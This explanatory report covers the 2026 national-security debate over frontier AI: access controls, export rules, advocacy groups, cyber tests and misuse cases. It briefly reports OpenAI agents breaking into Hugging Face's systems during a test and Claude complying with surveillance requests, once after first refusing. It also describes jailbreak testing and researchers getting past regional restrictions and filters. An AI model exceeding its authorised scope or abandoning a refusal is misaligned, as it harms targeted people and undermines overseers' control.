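# National security arguments for stricter AI regulation, and the dispute over foreign access to frontier models

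## What are frontier models, and how can access to them be controlled?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all make them. A single model can write software, read contracts, help design a drug and look for security holes in other people's computers. Some of those abilities would also be useful to a criminal or a hostile state, so governments have started to treat the models as a national security matter. Much of the argument is about who may use a model, through what channel, and who can cut them off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

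Guidance from the US intelligence agencies, quoted by the House Republican Policy Committee in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines frontier models as general-purpose systems "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. The list of models that qualify changes from month to month, as better ones appear and older ones drop out. An executive order of 2 June 2026 uses a different category, the "covered frontier model". Officials decide which models belong in it with a classified test of cyber capabilities, so outsiders cannot look up the threshold.

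### One model, three ways to reach it

One frontier model is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, learned in training. As the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run their own copy.

Most people use the model through a chat window. A user logs in to an account and types a question, which is sent to a data centre. Chips there use the model's weights to compute an answer, which is sent back to the user. The weights stay in the data centre, and Anthropic can see the account, the question and the answer.

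A company can also call the model from its own software, through a programming interface (API). A bank's fraud tool, for example, might automatically send Fable 5 a batch of transactions every few minutes. At launch, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it produced. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned clients that such calls can be built into internal tools, sales platforms, code-management systems and autonomous agents, some of which switch to the newest model automatically. Anthropic then knows which company holds the account, but may know nothing about the person using that company's software. The chat window and the API are both forms of hosted access, meaning that the model stays on the developer's servers.

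Someone could also run a model from their own copy of its weights. Anthropic does not give out Fable 5's weights, so a copy could come only through theft, an insider or a change in Anthropic's policy. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs, and anyone may download them, run them on their own machines and retrain the model. Users need no account, and no company can log or block what they do. Andrew Reddie, who directs a risk and security lab at Berkeley, notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that nobody can practically contain a model's spread after publication. With a hosted model, he says, people abroad get access to a capability, but the technology itself does not cross the border.

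### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to try to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes Fable 5's filters, which are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen the traffic. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers to copy some of its abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. In Anthropic's early figures, this happened in under 5% of sessions. The company deliberately made the filters broad, and at launch most biology and chemistry questions went to Opus, including harmless ones.

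Anthropic also offers the same weights with some of the filters off. Claude Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards. At launch, only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it, through a programme Anthropic runs with the US government. A planned scheme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber ones. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different permissions, so it is hard to say whether the model is dangerous without specifying which permissions apply.

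A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works broadly. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, and found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance is probably beyond any developer at present. It aims instead to ensure that jailbreaks either work only in particular cases or require a lot of resources to find, and it keeps 30 days of traffic so that it can spot the ones that work. Anthropic has an interest in that standard because it sells the model, but Reddie, writing from outside the company, similarly argues that a regime demanding perfect technical control might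 leave no room for useful frontier models.

### Five points of control

Controls on access to a frontier model can apply to user accounts, safeguards, servers, model weights or chips. How well each control works depends on how the user reaches the model.

| Point of control | Chat window | A company's software | Copied file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer can vet or ban the user | Developer can vet the company, often not the people behind it | No effect |
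| Safeguards | Filters divert risky requests | Filters divert risky requests, including those from automated agents | Filters stay behind on the server; the holder can retrain the model |
| Server | Developer can withdraw the model | Developer can withdraw the model, and products that rely on it may fail | No effect |
| Weights | No effect, since the user never receives them | No effect, for the same reason | Security and export rules can prevent the copy, but cannot recall it |
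| Chips | No direct effect on the user, who needs none | No direct effect on the user, who needs none | Limits whether the holder can run the model at scale |

Providers can restrict access by account, but accounts are a poor way to sort users by nationality. A login or payment card does not show citizenship, and an American company's account may serve engineers in several countries. Rozenshtein gives this as the reason an order about foreigners also cut off Americans' access to Anthropic's models.

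Safeguards filter requests by their content, regardless of who sends them. A harmless foreign user can therefore usually use the model freely, while a harmless American biologist may have legitimate requests refused. The bluntest control is to cut off access at the server. A developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, but nobody can withdraw a copy that someone else has downloaded.

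A rule about weights would hardly affect ordinary customers, because they never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that it would instead affect the developer's own foreign staff, possibly including the researchers who would fix whatever flaw had worried the government.

Restricting chips is the most indirect way to control access to frontier models, and the only one that still works after someone steals the weights. Whoever holds the weights needs advanced chips to run the model for many users, and many more to train a rival. Chips are also physical objects that have to cross a border, but a buyer who cannot import them can rent time on them in someone else's data centre. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, calls this "remote access". It differs from hosted access to a model, because a customer who rents chips can run or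 train its own model, while a customer of Fable 5 gets only the model's answers.

### The vocabulary of export control

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send a sensitive item or technology to foreign recipients. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It does so under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises. According to BIS (2024), whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient, and what the recipient will do with it.

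The relevant recipients are foreign persons. Under the 2018 Act, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a foreign person is any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", a group that includes refugees. Companies and other bodies are foreign persons if they are not organised under US law. The term is narrower than "foreign national" in everyday speech because it excludes, for example, a Brazilian with a green card.

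BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A chip designer in California who shows controlled drawings to a colleague on a work visa has therefore exported them under the law. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, laboratories and computer companies among the usual applicants for deemed export licences, and exempts fundamental research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that a foreign person in the United States may operate controlled equipment without a licence, but may need one to receive the technology or source code behind it. Lawyers disagree about whether typing questions into a hosted model counts as any kind of export.

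BIS normally publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter. In the letter, BIS tells the company that particular transactions now need a licence on national security or foreign policy grounds, and explains how it will judge applications. Ignoring the letter carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. The letters appeal to the government because they are fast. BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022, before issuing a general rule that October, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer in that story complained that the letters covered items that were not on any control list and did not treat everyone equally.

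Two other bodies recur in the dispute, and neither can issue a licence. One is the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in the White House through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. Its director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*. The director advises and coordinates, but Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* notes that the post has no independent legal authority. When the office asks a company to hold a model back, it cannot by itself compel the company to agree.

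The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests frontier models, often before their release. It too relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* that the institute's director told a parliamentary committee it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

### From chips to models

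Until 2026, US export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. The October 2022 rule required licences for a wide range of chip-related exports to China. Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the top ten importers.

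The Biden administration attempted broader controls with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for some buyers and quotas of computing power for some countries. The rule also included export controls on model weights, which were the first, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). These covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), but not open-weight models.

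The weight control never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A control on model weights was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

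The November rule went back to chips, and to the rental problem. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides a large volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing capacity. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, provided the supplier files a report. (The rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI since an executive order earlier that autumn.)

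### Safe to release, or safe for whom?

Much of this debate mixes two questions, whether a model is safe to release at all and who may use it.

Pre-release review, in which a government tests a model before the public gets it, addresses the first question. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary version led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber defence agency, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and Commerce. Developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the standards are confidential and that neither side has to say whether a given model went through the process. Export controls address the second question, but they do not restrict access by Americans, even those who would use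 a model recklessly.

The two questions can have different answers. A jailbreak that lets a foreign hacker extract an attack tool works equally well for a domestic one, so a flaw in the safeguards is a reason to fix the model or withdraw it for everyone. But a government might judge a model's safeguards excellent and still not want a rival's weapons laboratory to use it for ordinary engineering. Reddie thinks policymakers are moving from the first question, whether a model should exist, to the second, who should have it and for what.

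The questions are related, because the risk of a release depends partly on who receives it. Anthropic relied on this in its own launch, when it judged the same weights fit for the general public with the filters on and for a few vetted defenders with some of them off. But it chose those defenders for their work and because it could vet them, and nationality is only a rough proxy for either.

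## Who wants stricter rules in the name of national security, and what is their argument?

Calls for stricter rules on frontier AI come from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, from Senator Bernie Sanders, and from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own products the rules would cover. They rarely set out the case step by step, but most versions come down to this:

1. Frontier models have abilities that would help someone carry out an attack.
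2. The companies that hold these models work under fewer safeguards than other dangerous industries do.
3. Commercial competition pushes the companies to release models quickly.
4. The state must therefore set the rules and enforce them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases most of his case for stricter rules on what AI models can do. In January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI might be "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He thought such AI might be a year or two away, or more. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he treated the threat as present. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he argued, could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He expects biological risks to follow. Amodei knows the model better than outsiders do, but he also sells it,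 and calling it dangerous partly implies that it is powerful.

Amy Kremer, who chairs the conservative group Humans First, puts more weight on the lack of safeguards, and told Fox News in October that the technology sector has far fewer federal ones than other industries, as Mint reported. She is broadly right, since federal law does not regulate AI models, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026). At the state level, Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported to make developers more open about their safety procedures and tests. But disclosure is a much lighter duty than an aircraft maker's, since a regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft.

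The premise about competition has support from the companies themselves. Fortune (2026) reported the charge that the labs care more about beating each other than about safety. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. RTHK reports its argument that a pause by one company would hand the industry to less cautious rivals. If that is right, even a company that wants to slow down would lose ground by doing so alone, and a rule that binds all of them would solve that problem.

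This argument supports rules for companies whether or not their users or employees are foreign. To justify limits on foreign access, an advocate also has to claim that foreign users or employees raise the risk more than American ones do. Humans First moved towards that claim during 2026.

### The Humans First campaign

Humans First sent Trump an open letter on 15 May 2026 asking for an executive order that would require testing, vetting and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment. More than 60 people signed it, including Bannon and, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, around three dozen church leaders. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes the letter: "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves."

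The signatories also worried about what companies might do with a model before selling it. The Daily Beast quotes their warning that dangerous systems could be "used by the companies themselves". A review that covers only public releases would miss that danger. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test.

The letter's best-known passage compares frontier AI with nuclear materials and aviation, which governments regulate differently. Once a regulator has certified an airliner, airlines around the world can buy it and almost anyone can buy a ticket. Governments let very few people hold enriched uranium, and they care a great deal about which country it goes to. A government that treats frontier models like airliners therefore needs a good test, while one that treats them like uranium needs a list of permitted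 holders. Amodei thinks aviation is the right guide now, but that the most powerful systems may later look more like nuclear material and call for harsher measures.

The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the letter's signatories complained that some firms had openly discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values. By the autumn, Humans First had made concern about foreign access part of its programme. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reported on 16 October that the group had published an "America First AI Policy" platform containing both measures.

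Two weeks later Kremer warned about the companies' foreign employees. Casiano (2026) covered the warning for Fox News on 30 October in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*. "This is a national security threat," Kremer said. She argued that a spy would not need to steal a whole model, because it would be enough to find out what a company is working on and who its partners and adversaries are.

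That may well be true, but it is a different argument from the one in May, because testing a model before release would not stop an engineer from leaking research plans, and visa rules don't apply to reckless American users. Mint cited two cases alongside her warning. Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a conference room, and a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets to benefit China. The OpenAI engineer is a Saudi citizen with a green card, so a licence requirement for foreign persons would not have covered him.

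### Where Humans First came from

According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, two staff members of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026. It launched in March as a nonpartisan group with a left wing and a right wing. In April it rebranded as a conservative organisation chaired by Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped to organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

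Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser of Humans First, told NBC News in March that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and given it an initial loan, to be repaid from donations (*MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*). Kremer later told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and declined to say how large it was. Humans First did not answer Transformer's question about other funders.

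Critics on the right took this as proof that Humans First was a front. Jordan Schachtel, in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, called the group a "censorship vehicle" built by effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the essay, and Elon Musk called it troubling. In July, Tylor Budowich of the Innovation Council, which backs Trump's AI plans, told Townhall (2026) that Humans First was a "front-group" trying to divide conservatives.

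Kremer denies it. She told the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that her group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who finances much of effective altruism, and that he had not given to the Center for several years. The Center said publicly that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better. Transformer puts the grants from Moskovitz's main funding body to the Center at more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. (The same body is Transformer's own main funder, as Transformer discloses.)

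The critics are right about the founders and the loan, but nobody has shown that a donor controls what Kremer says. Several critics have interests of their own, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and Musk runs an AI company. The group's origins have no bearing on whether frontier models are dangerous, but they matter to its claim to speak for a conservative movement. Transformer's reporter met more than 30 people at a Humans First protest in New Jersey. Those interviewed had come to stop a local data centre, and most knew little about the group beyond its name.

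The security argument is older than Humans First. In 2025 the CAIS Action Fund, the Center's lobbying arm, was already promoting a strategy of "nonproliferation, deterrence, and competitiveness" that included tighter export controls on AI chips.

### Same threat, different remedies

Humans First and Amodei both want the government to be able to stop a release. Amodei would limit that power to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before his, is weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, and that most of what the scheme would need does not exist yet. This also complicates the comparison with aviation, where inspectors work from settled standards. The people who would certify a frontier model still have to agree on thresholds and find qualified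 assessors.

In September the companies' leaders sounded more alarmed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said managing the risks ahead "could go very wrong", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that nobody is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly (The Washington Times, 2026). According to Mint, OpenAI and Anthropic warned that advanced systems could pose direct risks to humanity, and their chief executives called for regulation and rigorous testing.

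Pachocki also asked governments to make international coordination a top priority. Amodei had gone further at the end of July, when he joined more than 1,000 technology workers in asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Such coordination means agreements with foreign governments, a very different policy from visa restrictions. Trump rejected international coordination at the United Nations in September, dismissing any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

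Some observers think such broad warnings do harm. When Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, published one in September, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) thought its generalities would only raise public fear and lead to "terrible policy". The journalist Ian Krietzberg agreed, and noted that Coxon had revealed no specific wrongdoing by OpenAI or Anthropic. The criticism seems fair if the warnings are treated as evidence, because a legislator cannot write a testing standard from a statement that things could go very wrong.

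Members of Congress do not split along party lines. Sanders has introduced a bill to pause the training of advanced models. In August, Senate Democrats led by Kirsten Gillibrand made a more commercial case, arguing that unclear restrictions were driving American companies to cheaper Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). The Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (2026) released a letter that month calling for a public framework in statute, on the ground that clear standards would strengthen national security.

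Among Republicans, Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton have backed guardrails, and an AI safety group is spending $15 million to support them and two colleagues, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Other conservatives would rather restrict hardware. Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, reported that Heritage Action and two other groups were pressing House leaders to limit China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them. But in September Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked a bill that would have required a kill switch for rogue AI systems, objecting to regulating an entire industry that way.

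Opponents of strict rules also argue from national security. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the prevailing view in the White House in May was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light, and even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. If the greatest danger is that China pulls ahead, a rule that delays American models is a security risk. Someone can therefore oppose a licensing system while accepting that the models are dangerous, that safeguards are thin and that companies are racing. The strength of this argument depends largely on how long the tests would take and how close Chinese companies are to American ones.

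### What the public wants

Many Americans in both parties are uneasy about AI. Transformer cites a 2025 Pew Research poll in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll, which Kremer likes to use, in which 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails. The America First Policy Institute's *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* reports that 60% of Americans do not believe US companies will develop and use AI responsibly.

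Support for the security argument in particular is harder to find. "Guardrails" could mean a licensing system or a rule about chatbots for children. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined two issues, and many people who dislike data centres are thinking about their electricity bills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships. Seismic would presumably have preferred the opposite result, so the finding deserves some weight.

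### Securitisation

Political scientists use the word "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a security threat to justify exceptional measures. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s. In their account, a person with some authority declares that something vital is in danger. If the audience accepts this, the government can bypass ordinary politics, for example by acting in secret or without a vote. People can securitise a real danger, and the theory is about how they then make decisions.

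*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, applied the term to AI after the June order against Anthropic. RUSI saw the question of who may use frontier models moving from open politics into the narrower field of national security.

Existing national security powers are very useful to advocates who want rules soon, because the government can use them without waiting for Congress. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, while models change beyond recognition. The Commerce Department was able to act against Anthropic three days after Fable 5's launch because it used powers it believed it already had. Advocacy groups have looked for other powers of this kind. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for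 national defence, to make labs report on cyber and weapons risks.

The framing also gives conservatives a reason to support regulation that they might otherwise oppose. It is unclear how much this has achieved. Trump signed his executive order on model testing less than three weeks after the Humans First letter, but the Daily Beast had reported in May that the administration was already considering an order to block unsafe models. The order he signed was instead voluntary, which disappointed Sanders and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. Steinhauser, who had signed the letter, told California Insider that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily".

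Secrecy is the most obvious drawback. In September a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objected to the confidentiality of the White House's testing framework. The signatories accepted that officials might need to withhold some details, but thought that the government had a duty to disclose its standards and procedures, and that secrecy put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. The same organisation had earlier argued that AI was a security matter. It proposed emergency powers in May, and in July it published a letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that cited national security in asking for a federal investigation of the OpenAI incident.

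The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the harsher charge that Trump has in effect created a licensing system for frontier models without explicit authority from Congress. Officials in such a system could favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one, and outsiders would struggle to detect it without knowing the standard officials applied. Amodei demands protections against such favouritism, though he wants the government to have more power than it has now.

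Focusing on national security can also draw attention away from other reasons for regulating AI. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of stories about children manipulated by chatbots, and about adults whom AI had helped to commit crimes or take their own lives. A classified test of a model's hacking abilities would not detect any of those harms.

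## What evidence is there that frontier models threaten national security?

The case for stricter rules starts from the claim that frontier models would help someone carry out an attack. The evidence comes from tests, records of misuse and accidents. Tests show what a model can do in conditions the tester has chosen, often with its safeguards off. Records of misuse show that hostile people want a model's help and sometimes get it, but they seldom show how well those people would have done without it. Accidents, in which a model breaks into a system nobody told it to attack, show that models can carry out attacks outside the laboratory, though the accidents disclosed so far have done little damage.

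### Hacking tests

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model Amodei later used as his main example. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the model had by itself found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave access to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

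Anthropic was describing its own product, and sceptics suspected hype. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a weakness in a piece of software (a vulnerability), and working out how to use it to do something the software's owner has forbidden (exploiting it).

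Epoch combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch thinks people had some reason to argue that the two models were equal, since several early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview and both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks.

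The index mostly measures one stage of an attack. Many of the benchmarks describe the flaw to the model, so the model does not have to find it. One of them, ExploitGym, also switches off the standard defences. The jump is still large, and Epoch calls it unambiguous, but the trend alone would have brought frontier models to the same level by about November 2026.

Epoch was much less sure about models' ability to find flaws. No benchmark was hard enough to measure this ability, so Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free model use, and people who search much harder will find more flaws with almost any decent model.

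The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as good as elite human researchers. Epoch's explanation is that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage is probably in judging which flaws are real and serious, which saves human experts a lot of time.

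The UK AI Security Institute tested whether the model could combine these skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, in which a model has to work its way through a whole network. Epoch notes that Mythos Preview finished one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model had finished it. But Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

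Mythos 5, which followed in June, is modestly better. On the security firm Irregular's benchmark of complete attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5's filters flag a request, is weaker but still succeeded in 16.6% of runs.

### Encryption

In the autumn, AI companies also began to report results about the mathematics behind encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on two "post-quantum" standards, newer methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. According to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*, nobody has demonstrated a practical attack on either standard. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reported that Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

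Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's cyber defence agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement, summarised in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies said American companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. They did not name the systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to them, but they expected criminals and US adversaries to gain similar capabilities.

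The NSA sounded more worried in its own advisory that day. It called the AI discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two assessments are compatible if the joint statement describes the present and the advisory describes the coming years.

The warning is difficult to judge from outside because, as Coin Insider points out, the government has not said which discoveries prompted it or whether they go beyond Anthropic's papers. Those papers would be an odd reason to hurry, since they concern post-quantum methods, which the agencies want everyone to adopt. The internet company Cloudflare called the research purely theoretical and said that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already had post-quantum protection.

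Unlike most software flaws, however, broken encryption could expose files that were copied before the weakness was discovered, and a patch would not protect those copies. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a discovery in 2030 could reveal a diplomatic message stolen in 2026.

It therefore matters who makes the discovery first. An American company can warn its government, as these companies did, while a foreign intelligence service would probably keep quiet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks some future AI discoveries could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. That is a reason to keep the strongest models away from rivals, but also a reason not to slow American companies down, as opponents of strict rules have long argued.

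### What hostile users have done

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, is the most detailed public account of misuse so far. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included criminals, propagandists and suspected state groups, with several based in China, Russia and Iran.

The most serious hacking case is a Russian espionage campaign. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that links the group behind it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers used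 Claude to help build and maintain their tools, research targets and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while people mainly adjusted the automated workflows.

Much of the Chinese and Iranian activity was surveillance. Users linked to Chinese police and state security had Claude write briefings about dissidents, some of them abroad. Another user in China compiled reports from public sources on American microwave weapons. Anthropic also banned 16 accounts tied to Iranian paramilitary and security agencies, which had used Claude to build tools for identifying and profiling people. Claude refused some of these requests and complied with others, and in one Chinese case it complied after first refusing.

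There were also six attempts to develop software for conventional weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, where the context suggests the Houthi militia was involved.

In most of these cases Claude did the work of a programmer, translator or junior analyst, faster and more cheaply than a person. Anthropic calls the difference AI makes "uplift" and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth, but nobody can rerun the Russian campaign without Claude to see what would have changed. Midnight Blizzard's best-known operation, the SolarWinds breach of 2020, took place before any chatbot could have helped much.

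The evidence that AI makes attackers more capable looks stronger for less skilled attackers. Anthropic describes criminals, apparently affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used AI agents for nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software provider. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out a sophisticated attack, which also makes it harder for investigators to tell whether a state or a criminal gang was responsible.

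Only one case of the misuse, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. The stronger safeguards and restricted access may have worked, or hostile users may already get what they need from ordinary models, in which case controls on the few most capable models would not affect most of this activity. Fable 5 was on the market for only about two months of the period, which is too short to tell which explanation is right.

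Google has also detected attempts by actors linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to use its Gemini model for hacking, disinformation, espionage and crime, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). Two companies with separate customers have found actors linked to much the same countries attempting much the same things, which is good evidence of demand for these uses. Neither company can tell how much it has missed, or what the same actors do with open-weight models.

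### The biology cases

Anthropic also described five cases of use that could support the development of biological weapons. These cases attracted the most attention and are the hardest to interpret. The users were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, and several were working on state-backed projects. Anthropic withheld their names and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

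| Research | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Filters blocked work on the funding application; Claude later helped to edit research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Weeks of help with planning and data analysis, all from older, weaker models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
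| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to optimise the toxins | Help with building both, largely unhindered by filters |
| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national research programme | Help with the research, and with progress reports that the researcher wanted kept vague |

In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical. Its filters had blocked the researcher from using the stronger models, which might have helped more. In the smallpox case, the filters allowed the work because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. They blocked little of the work in the toxin projects, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, while the toxin researchers were experts working on new molecules.

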